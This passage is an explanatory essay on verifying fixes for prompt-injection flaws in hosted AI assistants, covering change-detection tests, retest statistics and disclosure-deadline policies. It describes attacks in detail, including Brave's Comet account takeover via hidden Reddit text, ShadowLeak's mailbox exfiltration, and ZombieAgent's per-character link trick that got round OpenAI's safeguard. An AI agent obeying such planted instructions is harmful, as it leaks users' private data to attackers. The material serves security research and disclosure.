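Gao and colleagues send the same set of prompts on both occasions and collect two batches of answers. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the batches is then:

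*average matches within the old batch + average matches within the new batch − 2 × average matches between the batches*

Suppose two 50-token answers match at 20 positions on average when both come from the same batch, but at 14 when they come from different batches. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14), or 12. If the model has not changed, answers from different batches should match about as often as answers from the same batch, so the distance should be near zero.

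Some distance between the two batches will appear by chance. To allow for this, the tester can pool the batches, then repeatedly split the pool at random and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a distance as large as the original one, the tester concludes that the model or something around it has changed.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages as prompts and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. The simulated alterations included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing, and watermarking, which leaves a statistical trace in the text. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial offerings of Llama models for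 less than $1 each and found that 11 gave answers statistically different from those of the models Meta had released.

A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), tested this method on a quantized version of a smaller model. The method's power, or its chance of detecting a real change, was usually close to 5%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would report a change that often even if the model had stayed the same. The paper also found large distances between copies of one model running on different serving software, so the test can report a change when the model is identical.

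Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by comparing probabilities instead of text. Some APIs return, with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely alternatives. The researchers sent a single letter, "x", asked for one token in reply, and averaged the logarithms over repeated requests. They then compared the averages from two periods and used the same kind of random reshuffling to test whether chance could explain the difference.

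Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on 290 altered versions of five small models, some with only a single step of extra training. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 at telling altered models from the originals, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for the older test. Chauvin and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, which may favour their method, but the cost difference is too large for that to matter much.

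They also monitored 189 offerings from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found at least 36 likely changes. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine across 14 offerings, or about two per offering per year. At that rate, a change could easily occur during a 90-day disclosure period, although many changes may be minor adjustments to software or hardware.

However, only 23% of the offerings accessible through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text. It searches for prompts to which two different next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can sharply alter which one appears. In laboratory tests, it performed about as well as methods that use probabilities, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the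 next best text-only method. The most recent work extends such checks to companies that resell access to other firms' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for these services.

### What a detected change says about one flaw

None of these tests can show that a vendor has fixed a particular flaw. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish a new model from a new system prompt, different serving software or different hardware. Even if the model is new, a change in its answer to the letter "x" does not show whether a hidden instruction in an email now works more or less often than before.

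A test that finds no change in the model's answers is also inconclusive, because the flaw may have been fixed elsewhere. GitHub stopped a data theft in Copilot Chat by turning off images, which didn't require changing the model, so a test of the model's answers could have found nothing. A safety classifier that blocks only messages resembling the reported attack would also leave answers to the test's Wikipedia passages unchanged. And the tests usually query a model through an API, so they would miss a repair to the instructions, filters or tools that a product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot adds.

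The tests can still help a researcher who starts collecting the model's answers on the day of the report. If the attack stops working in the same week that the answers shift, a model update is more likely to be the explanation. If the answers stay the same, the vendor may have changed another part of the product, or the attack may have failed by chance. Either way, the researcher has a dated observation to put to the vendor.

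Gao and colleagues mention a version of their test that could suit a disclosure dispute better. Instead of comparing all the words in two answers, it scores each answer by whether it passes an automatic check. They consider this a weaker way to detect changes in general, because a model can change a great deal and still pass the check equally often. In a disclosure dispute that is an advantage, because if the check is whether the attack succeeded, the test ignores changes that don't affect the attack's success rate. The researcher needs enough attempts from before the change to compare the rates, and can't collect them once the vendor has updated the server.

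## How can a researcher confirm a fix before the deadline when outputs vary?

The same attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a few failed attempts could be due to chance rather than a fix. A retest therefore has to estimate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated effect.

### Why identical requests give different results

Much of the variation occurs because the software is designed to choose tokens with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should get identical answers.

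When outputs vary, researchers often don't confirm a fix before the deadline. Outputs can vary even at temperature 0. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model from the Qwen family to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that all the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

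The cause was rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

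Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26. A vendor that finds the repeatable version too slow for everyday service could still use it to compare the product before and after a fix, but an outside researcher cannot turn it on.

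Outputs can also vary because of the product around the model. Perplexity, which makes the AI web browser Comet, lets subscribers to its most expensive plan choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. An attack that works on one model may fail on another, so the result can change if a product switches models without telling the user.

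Test results can also depend on the account used. Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* relays a description of an attack that told Comet to consult its memory and connected services. On a new account with an empty memory and no mailbox connected, there would be nothing for the same attack to steal. A staged rollout can also give one account the fix before another.

Repeating a test averages out the random choice of tokens, but if every attempt uses an account that already has the fix, the researcher can't tell whether other accounts still have the flaw.

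### How many failures are enough?

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* failures in a row is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The table applies this formula to attacks with different success rates. The third column gives the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out each rate with 95% confidence, meaning that an attack with that success rate would fail that many times in a row less than 5% of the time.

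| Attack success rate | Chance of ten failures in a row | Failures needed to rule the rate out with 95% confidence | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 3% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 35% | 29 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 59 | 99% |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 63% |

Ten failures in a row are strong evidence of a change if the attack used to work 30% of the time, because an unchanged product would produce them only 3% of the time. They are weak evidence if the attack used to work 5% of the time, because an unchanged product would then produce them 60% of the time. Low rates still matter, as the last column shows, because an attacker who can send a hundred emails has a good chance of success with an attack that works 1% of the time.

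The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating the highest success rate, *p*, that remains plausible after *n* attempts to reproduce the flaw have all failed. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Sixty failures therefore put the rate below about 5%, and 300 put it below about 1%. The shortcut is less accurate with few attempts. For ten failures, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

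Some researchers use a stricter, two-sided version, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error in the direction that matters here. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, uses it to show that a unanimous vote needs at least six voters to establish a true share above one half. By the same formula, six consecutive failures in a retest rule out only success rates above about 46%. A researcher needs 72 consecutive failures to rule out a 5% success rate and 368 to rule out 1%.

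"95% confidence" is also easy to misread as a 95% chance that the vendor has fixed the flaw. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the fix is equally likely to work completely or to leave the attack succeeding 5% of the time. After ten failed attacks, the chance that the fix works has risen only from 50% to 63%. After 59 failed attacks it is about 95%, but it would be lower for a researcher who trusted the vendor less at the start.

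Partial improvements are harder to measure than complete ones. PPC Land reports that Anthropic tested its Claude for Chrome extension in August 2025 on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. If a single attack had those two rates, ten attempts would all fail 7% of the time before the change and 30% of the time after it. A researcher would need about 150 attempts before the change and another 150 after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. At the lower rate, an attacker with 20 tries would still succeed at least once 91% of the time. But Anthropic's figures are averages, so some attacks in the set may work every time and others never.

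A single successful attempt shows that the attack still works, but the vendor may have reduced its success rate, for example from 40% to 1%.

This is only true if the researcher can tell when an attack has succeeded. For the email assistant, the researcher can put a new random code in the mailbox before each attempt. The attack worked if that code appears in the log of the server that plays the attacker's part. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful, and researchers often use a second language model for this. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that such a model can give different verdicts on the same answer, and proposes counting a prompt as a consistent jailbreak only if all of several verdicts are "harmful".

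Requiring five verdicts to agree reduces false alarms, but adding that rule in a retest could make a fix look better than it is. Suppose a judge calls a borderline answer harmful 80% of the time. If a researcher required one harmful verdict before the fix and five out of five afterwards, the success rate would drop from 80% to 33% even though the product was giving the same answers. The researcher should choose the test for success before reporting the flaw and use the same test after the fix.

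### When attempts are not independent

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. If a researcher makes 300 attempts with one payload, on one account, in one afternoon, the result is weak evidence about other payloads, accounts or times.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) had the same difficulty when testing AI systems on programming tasks. It recorded 2,705 runs, but treated runs on the same task as "repeated observations, not independent samples" and based its statistics on the number of tasks. There were few tasks, and none of the comparisons between methods reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

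A standard correction estimates how many independent attempts a set of linked attempts is equivalent to. It divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each session and *r* measures how closely results within a session resemble each other, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for identical results. For 60 attempts in six sessions of ten, with an *r* of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 60 attempts are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. If all 60 fail, the rule of three then puts the success rate below about 14%, rather than the 5% it would give for 60 independent attempts. The researcher rarely knows *r*, so the practical answer is to vary the conditions.

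Testing from several accounts is particularly useful when a vendor rolls out a fix in stages. If the fix has reached half of all accounts, a researcher who tests one account has a 50% chance of picking one that has the fix and wrongly concluding that everyone is protected. With five accounts chosen at random, the chance that all five have the fix is about 3%. But if only a tenth of accounts are still exposed, that chance rises to 59%.

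### Measuring the success rate before reporting

Some flaws in installed software also appear only intermittently. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), researchers checked patches written by an AI agent. They rebuilt the program with the patch, ran each proof of concept ten times and required that no run crash because of the flaw. They then ran the program's own tests to check that the patch had not broken anything else.

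By the arithmetic above, ten runs will probably miss a flaw that appears 5% of the time. But anyone with the program can run it thousands of times. They can also run the proof of concept on the old version to learn how often the flaw appears and whether the test still works.

A researcher can't go back to an old version of a hosted product. If an attack fails after a claimed fix, the vendor may have repaired the flaw or blocked the researcher's account, or the page containing the payload may have gone offline. A researcher could tell these explanations apart with the old version. The nearest substitute is the attack's success rate measured before reporting the flaw, because the vendor can change the product at any time afterwards.

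That first measurement also determines how many attempts the retest needs. If an attack worked in 24 of 60 attempts, the measured rate is 40%, with a 95% range of roughly 29% to 53%. Even if the true rate were 29%, nine failures in a row would be good evidence that something had changed. Showing that the attack now works less than 1% of the time would still take about 300 failures in a row. The researcher should state which claim the retest supports.

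At a public hacking contest at the DEF CON conference in 2024, organisers invited hackers to report flaws in OLMo, an open language model. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the hackers received a rubric that covered the significance of a flaw, the evidence for it and its consistency with the model's documentation. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, by an organiser of the event, explains that AI errors are hard to prove because AI systems behave statistically. The organisers therefore paid for reports backed by a set of test cases in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

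A report in this form lets both sides rerun the same cases after a fix, but the organiser says that handling such reports by hand would be a burden for companies.

### A retest protocol

No standard procedure exists for retesting a hosted AI product, but the statistics suggest one:

1. Before reporting, save the exact payload, the user's request and the account settings. Run the attack at least 60 times over several days and record how often it works.
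2. Write several reworded versions and measure them too. Keep one or two out of the report until after the retest, so that the vendor cannot have built its filter around them, and then send them. The cost is that the vendor has fewer examples to work from at first.
3. When the vendor claims a fix, ask when it deployed the change and which platforms and models have it.
4. Repeat the original payload and the reworded versions on several accounts, at different times of day and on different days. Include an account that the vendor cannot connect with the report, and use only accounts and data that belong to the researcher.
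5. In each session, ask the assistant about a harmless fact that appears only in the message containing the payload. If it cannot answer, it may never have read the message, and the failed attack is weak evidence about how the model treats hidden instructions.
6. Log every attempt, including the failures, with its time, account, displayed model name and result.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications* stored a hash of every prompt and stopped the analysis if a hash changed or a run was missing. A researcher who does the same with their log can show a sceptical vendor that the payload was the same before and after the fix, and that nobody left out inconvenient results.

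The fix is incomplete if any reworded version of the original prompt still triggers the flaw. Even if none does, someone may still find a wording that works.

### Fitting the retest into a week

Suppose the researcher who reported the flaw in the email assistant gives seven days' notice of publication on a Monday, and the vendor replies that day that it has deployed a fix. Each attempt to reproduce the flaw involves placing a new code in the mailbox, sending the message, asking for a summary and checking the server log. This takes three minutes, so sixty attempts take three hours.

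Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 failed attempts in a row. A researcher who starts on Tuesday and makes 60 attempts a day finishes on Saturday, which leaves two of the seven days to question the vendor and revise the article.

The researcher wants to spread those attempts across five accounts and five versions of the attack. Each day, every account runs the original payload four times and each of four reworded versions twice. After five days, the original has failed all 100 times and each reworded version all 50 times. By the rule of three, the original's success rate is at most about 3%, and each reworded version's is at most about 6%. The 1% limit applies only to the average success rate across all 300 attempts.

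The schedule has little slack. If the vendor deploys its fix on Thursday instead, the researcher has time for at most 240 attempts. If the vendor changes the product again during the week, the researcher has to start the count over, because the earlier failures were on a different version. A successful attempt would end the work early by showing that the attack still worked.

The vendor could remove most of this time pressure by announcing the fix weeks before the disclosure deadline. Researchers can also give longer notice for attacks that rarely work, since confirming a fix for those takes the most attempts.

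### Brave's report on Comet

A 2025 case shows that a careful researcher can test a fix, find that it seems to work, and still be wrong. Brave makes a web browser with its own AI assistant, Leo. While comparing Leo with rival products, Brave's security staff found that one of them, Comet, could not tell a user's instructions from text on a web page. Chaikin and Sahib describe the attack and give a timeline in *Agentic Browser Security*.

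The researchers hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant read the comment and opened the user's Perplexity account page to find their email address. It then started a new login, which made Perplexity email the user a one-time password. The user was already logged in to Gmail, so the assistant could open the mailbox and read the password. It posted the address and password as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

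Brave found the flaw and reported it to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and deployed a first fix. Brave retested the next day, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. Brave's timeline has no further entries until 11 August, when it gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication.

On 13 August, Brave ran what it called its final testing and concluded that the vulnerability "appears to be patched". It published on 20 August, 26 days after the report. It tested again after publishing and found that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here". Brave added a correction to its post and reported the problem to Perplexity again. Willison (2025) mentioned the correction on 25 August, so Brave had found the problem within five days of publishing.

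Perplexity's position was that it had repaired the flaw. Its head of communications, Jesse Dwyer, said, "This vulnerability is fixed", and added that the company had worked directly with Brave to find and repair it. SQ Magazine's *Comet browser security flaw exposed user data* credits the statement to the news site CNET and places it after Brave's publication. PPC Land notes that Perplexity did not publish an account of which vulnerabilities it had addressed and which problems in the design remained. (Both outlets give a later date for Brave's first report than Brave's own timeline does.)

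The two companies may have meant different things by "fixed". Dwyer spoke of "this vulnerability", which could mean the Reddit attack Brave had demonstrated. Brave's correction refers to a "kind of attack", which suggests a different payload or a related method worked. If so, both statements could be true.

The original attack may also have still worked, but rarely. Chaikin and Sahib do not report how many attempts they made on 13 August, how often the attack had worked in July or what they changed when they tested again. Ten failed attempts would have ruled out only success rates above 26%. Perplexity could also have changed Comet in the week between the final test and publication. Another retest just before publication, with reworded versions of the attack, might have caught the problem in time, but nobody can be sure without knowing what Brave eventually found.

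As a result, a detailed description of the attack was public while attacks of that kind still worked. The number of people at risk was limited, because Perplexity then offered Comet only to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan and some people on a waiting list. Brave also had a commercial reason to find fault with Comet, and Willison thought Brave was open to the same criticism, since he doubts that anyone can build such a browser feature safely. But Brave had first published a finding in its competitor's favour and only later corrected it, and "appears to be" was a reasonable hedge for this kind of evidence. The hedge would have been more useful if Brave had also reported the number of attempts.

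Outside testers had also looked for such attacks before release. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a review in which the security firm got the agent to open Gmail and send the user's messages to an outside server. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". If he meant the first release, on 9 July 2025, the fixes evidently left other routes to the same harm, because Brave found another way into the user's Gmail about two weeks after that release.

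In October 2025, Perplexity's security team called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry". The company later released BrowseSafe, which detects 91% of such attacks, according to The Decoder. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of escaping detection, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of ten attempts escaped. That attempt would still have to manipulate the model, so 61% is not the attack success rate. But because an attack can be blocked by chance, a researcher who sees a few blocked learns little about the remaining risk.

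### Choices at the deadline

A researcher may reach the disclosure deadline without enough evidence to say whether the fix works. One option is to wait longer before disclosing. Anthropic does this for flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. According to VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, Anthropic also reserves the right to adjust deadlines entirely in extenuating circumstances.

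At 60 attempts a day, a 14-day extension would allow 840 more attempts. The extension is worthwhile if the vendor deployed its fix too late for a proper retest, or if the researcher has found a version of the attack that still works and the vendor is repairing it. It is harder to justify when several hundred retest attempts have already failed. More failed attempts would lower the highest plausible success rate but never bring it to zero, so waiting for certainty would delay publication indefinitely.

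Waiting is also risky if attackers may already know about the flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) argued that maintainers should refuse to keep flaws secret when a language model found them, because others may have used the same tool and told nobody. VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's ledger gives this some support. Several patches appeared before Anthropic reported the flaw, which may mean that somebody else had found it independently.

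Another participant in the discussion, writing as ROI AI, replied that publishing such reports puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. ROI AI claimed to use language models to collect flaws that careless engineers had spelled out in public, but thought it reasonable to work on a change in public as long as the sensitive details were left out.

Bachmeyer's argument is stronger for open-source software, where anyone who reads a report can help write the patch. Outsiders can't repair a hosted product, but they can stop using a feature or disconnect their email without knowing the payload.

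A researcher can therefore publish on time and withhold the details. Brave did this with another browser in October 2025. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib wrote that they were holding back one vulnerability at the request of its unnamed vendor and planned to publish more the following week. They later released the details and identified the browser as Opera Neon.

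The protection this gives depends on what the researcher leaves out. Mindgard, an AI security company, lists unpublished findings with the vendor's name, a title and the status "Upcoming". Some of its titles identify the component and the weakness, which could help a skilled attacker start looking for the flaw. For prompt injection, even a general description may be enough for an attack, because an attacker who knows that an assistant obeys hidden text in Reddit comments can write a new payload.

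The researcher could instead publish the full account and mark the status of the fix as uncertain. For the email assistant, the researcher could write, for example, that the attack worked in 24 of 60 attempts before the report, and in none of 300 attempts on five accounts between two given dates after the vendor announced a fix. The notice would also list the platforms the researcher did not test and the changes the vendor says it made. Customers could then judge the risk themselves, and they would find a later correction easier to understand because they would know the evidence for the first claim.

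Attackers who see a fix listed as uncertain may also decide that the method is worth trying. If the retest was short, the researcher should publish the notice on time but withhold the payload until more testing gives a clearer result. There is less reason to withhold details after a long retest in which no attack succeeded. If any version of the attack has worked since the fix, the notice should describe the fix as incomplete rather than uncertain.

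Leaving out the fix's status is the least helpful choice. Brave's October post gives the dates when Brave reported new attacks on the AI browsers Comet and Fellou and the date it published them, but does not state whether either company had fixed anything. Users could not tell from the timeline whether they were still exposed.

### Who should have to prove it?

One argument for making the vendor prove a fix is that its engineers can run the old and new versions side by side, read the logs and see which accounts have the change. They can also make thousands of attempts without paying for subscriptions or having their accounts suspended. A before-and-after comparison that would take a researcher a week might take the vendor an hour.

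The vendor also benefits when others believe its claim that a flaw is fixed, because closing the report ends an awkward correspondence and reassures customers. The vendor often controls the other judgements in the case too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves by opaque standards, so a top-severity flaw at one company may hardly matter at another. Requiring evidence of a fix would let outsiders examine at least one of these judgements.

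Two other reports about Comet show that a vendor's first assessment can be wrong. In August 2025, the security company LayerX reported that a malicious link could make the browser send out data from a user's email and calendar, and Perplexity replied that it saw no security impact. *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity’s Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that Perplexity later said it had found the issue independently and patched it. In October, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described hidden prompts that could make Comet display phishing links. Perplexity raised its classification of that flaw only after ActiveFence had published.

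Perplexity's account of the LayerX case also supports the opposite view. A spokesperson said LayerX had worded its report poorly and had not answered requests for clarification. A vendor can't block an attack or test a fix for it without understanding the attack, and the researcher knows it best. Companies that receive many weak reports have good reason to demand evidence before assigning engineers.

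OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* says that attacks in which outside text takes control of a user's agent "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". The threshold screens out reports based on one lucky attempt, but testing can also wrongly exclude an attack that meets it. An attack that works half the time has only a 62% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts. The passage also doesn't specify how many attempts to make.

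A threshold for accepting reports would be a poor test of a fix. If a change cut an attack's success rate from 50% to 20%, a new report of the same attack would fall below OpenAI's threshold, but an attacker with four tries would still succeed 59% of the time.

The more basic objection to putting the burden on vendors is that nobody can prove an attack will never work. A researcher could reject every fix by asking for a test with one more wording or one more account, so the vendor needs a standard it can meet.

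The fairest approach is to divide the work by what each side can do. The researcher should show that the attack worked, how often, and with which payloads, since only the researcher has that evidence at the start. Once the vendor claims a fix, it should state what it changed and give success rates, with the number of attempts, for those payloads and some reworded versions before and after the change. This is a limited amount of work and doesn't require the vendor to reveal its model or filters. If the vendor supplies no figures, the researcher can report that and publish the retest results.

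## Does a variant start a new disclosure clock?

A retest may show that the reported message no longer works but a reworded one does. The researcher and the vendor then have to agree on how long the vendor has to deal with the new message. If it belongs to the original report, the original disclosure deadline still applies, even if that is tomorrow. If it is a new flaw, the vendor may get another 90 days.

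### Four kinds of variant

Suppose the email assistant's vendor announces a fix and the researcher comes back with another attack. It could differ from the reported one in at least four ways:

- The researcher has only reworded the payload, for instance by translating the white paragraph into Portuguese.
- The payload is new but the technique is the same. The attacker still hides a paragraph in an email, but this one poses as a notice from the personnel department and asks for home addresses.
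- The technique is new but the root cause is the same. The attacker shares a file whose hidden text makes the assistant save an instruction to its memory, and the assistant follows that instruction the next time the user asks about mail.
- The route to the harm is new. A fault in the app's login page lets the attacker read the password-reset code directly, without any hidden instructions.

A reworded payload counts as the original flaw because the vendor already had a working example, and CERT/CC tells vendors to fix more than the example. A new payload that uses the same technique nearly always counts as the original flaw too, because the original report described the technique.

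The login fault is a new flaw. The attacker gets the same code, but nothing in the original report would have led an engineer to the login page. Other new routes are closer to the reported one. The Bing relay in SearchLeak, for example, was on the same approved list as the Teams relay in EchoLeak. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* describes a more distant route, through the environment in which ChatGPT runs code. A vendor that had just dealt with a leak through links would have a better excuse for missing that one.

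The hard case is a new technique with the same root cause as an earlier report. All prompt injection arguably has the same root cause, the model's inability to reliably separate instructions from data. If a shared root cause made two attacks the same flaw, the first prompt injection report against a product would cover every later one, and the deadline for all of them would soon pass. Bargury might accept that, since he sees little point in keeping individual injections private. But if two attacks counted as the same flaw only when they shared a technique, a vendor could make one narrow repair after another and get a full waiting period each time.

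It seems fairer to consider what the vendor could have found from the first report with reasonable effort. That test leaves borderline cases, but it explains why the Bing relay looks like unfinished work and the login fault does not.

### Rules for incomplete fixes

Until 2020, each Project Zero researcher decided whether to file an incomplete fix as a separate flaw or add it to the existing report. Willis (2020) announced that the team would always tell the vendor what was still wrong and add the details to the existing report, which "may already be public". It would not set a new deadline.

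Willis complained that vendors too often patched flaws by "papering over the cracks", so attackers could revive an exploit with minor changes. He also worried that the team's pressure for fast patches was making this worse. Under the same policy, the team therefore began waiting the full 90 days to publish, instead of publishing as soon as a fix appeared, partly so that vendors could use the remaining time to look for root causes and variants. Vendors got no extra time after a poor fix, but the wait gave them time to make a better one.

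A year later, Willis (2021) kept the rule and worded it to cover any "variant of a previously reported Project Zero bug". But under the new 90+30 policy, a vendor that fixed a flaw on day 20 could expect publication on day 50, so vendors that fixed flaws quickly had less time to look for variants than under the previous policy.

The rule also had a gap. In 2020, the team found that Microsoft had only partly fixed a Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0986, and gave the company another 90 days. HotHardware's *Google Project Zero Discloses Privilege Escalation Flaw In Windows After Incomplete Patch* quotes Maddie Stone, a researcher on the team, who did not think an incomplete patch deserved a new deadline but said the policy had not explicitly addressed this case. Presumably someone else had reported the original flaw, so Project Zero had no earlier report to add to. The 2021 wording also covers only the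 team's own reports.

It is unclear whether Project Zero still follows the rule. Its 90+30 policy, as posted in June 2026, had no clause on variants or incomplete fixes. Its FAQ has none either, and there Project Zero says only that it has helped vendors correct incomplete initial patches. *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public table of recent reports, lists each report's vendor, product, report date and deadline, but has no column linking a report to an earlier one, so readers can't tell from it whether a variant has received its own deadline.

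The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, sets a new, shorter deadline for flaws left by incomplete patches. In *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, Gorenc (2022) attributed this policy to a decline in the quality of patches and in what vendors tell customers about them. He wrote that customers could no longer estimate their risk and had to spend money applying corrected versions of bad patches.

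As of November 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* normally gives a vendor 120 days. After an incomplete or faulty patch, the period depends on the danger:

- 30 days for a critical flaw, if attackers are exploiting it or are about to
- 60 days for a critical or high-severity flaw, if the original patch gives some protection and exploitation is not imminent
- 90 days for everything else

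Under a literal reading of ZDI's policy, a critical flaw falls under "everything else" if the patch gives no protection but exploitation is not imminent. The vendor then gets a month longer than if the patch had partly worked, which ZDI probably did not intend. The policy covers services as well as products, so it could apply to a hosted AI assistant.

Rapid7 is stricter about patch bypasses, which it defines as cases "where a vendor believes they fixed an issue, but didn't". It tells the vendor and CERT/CC about a bypass at the same time, whereas for an ordinary flaw it gives the vendor 15 days before involving CERT/CC. It may then publish the details of the bypass immediately or wait up to 45 days, instead of the usual 60.

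A bypass in a hosted product also falls under Rapid7's category for hosted flaws, which keeps the usual 60 days. When two categories conflict, Rapid7 applies the shorter timeline, so the vendor would get at most the 45 days allowed for bypasses unless Rapid7 granted an extension. Rapid7 (2022) gives the example of a flaw in abandoned software that attackers are already exploiting, which it would publish within a couple of days instead of waiting a month and a half.

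One likely reason for the haste applies less to hosted products, because attackers cannot study a patch to ChatGPT to find out whether it is incomplete. They can still try variants of a published attack.

None of these rules gives the vendor a full new waiting period after a bad fix, but they differ on whether it should get any extra time.

### How common are bypasses in ordinary software?

Duo's *Zero Day Initiative Changes Disclosure Policy for Faulty Patches* quotes ZDI's Dustin Childs, who estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the flaws the programme was buying in 2022 resulted from incomplete or inadequate patches. Gorenc expected about 1,700 disclosures that year, so that would be roughly 170 to 340 such flaws.

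This estimate is a rough baseline. Bypasses may be overrepresented, because researchers choose what to sell to ZDI and a recent patch is a convenient place to look for another flaw. The estimate also measures the share of purchased flaws that came from bad patches, not the share of patches that were bad. Still, it suggests that incomplete fixes were a routine problem for software vendors well before they had to repair AI assistants.

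### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The security company Radware reported two related attacks on ChatGPT in 2025, the second after OpenAI had changed the product to stop the first. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail.

The attacker sent the user an email that appeared to be about a company restructuring. Hidden instructions told the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox, add them to the end of a link and open the link. The agent resisted at first, so Radware told it to encode the personal data, on the pretext that this would protect the data. OpenAI's servers opened the link, so the user saw nothing and their employer's network monitoring had nothing to detect. Radware says the final version worked every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how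 many tests it ran.

Radware submitted its report on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, the platform that handles OpenAI's bounty reports, and added a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced the attack on 18 September. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to The Record that the report had come through the bounty programme, but the statement quoted in *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* did not explain the repair.

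Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering links, so it would open a link only in the exact form it received. This restriction was sensible because earlier attacks needed ChatGPT to attach the stolen data to a link, and the rule prevented that however the attacker worded the email.

Radware got around it by supplying a set of prebuilt links, each standing for one character. The hidden instructions told ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the stolen data. ChatGPT never altered a link, and the attacker could read the data from the sequence of requests. CamoLeak had used much the same idea that summer, with image addresses that GitHub had already signed.

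Radware reported the variant on 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and forwarded it to OpenAI on 30 September. Four weeks later, Radware asked about progress and Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January.

| Event | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 18 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
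| Radware adds a stronger version | 19 June | 29 September |
| Fix | Early August | 16 December |
| Publication | 18 September | 8 January 2026 |
| Time from report to publication | 92 days | 104 days |

Radware's account dates the December fix but doesn't describe it. According to Particle's news summary, *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI stopped the agent from opening links found in emails unless they appear in a well-known public index or the user has supplied them. This restriction covers links used as written as well as altered ones. How well it works depends partly on how hard it is for attackers to get their own pages into that index.

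### One flaw or two?

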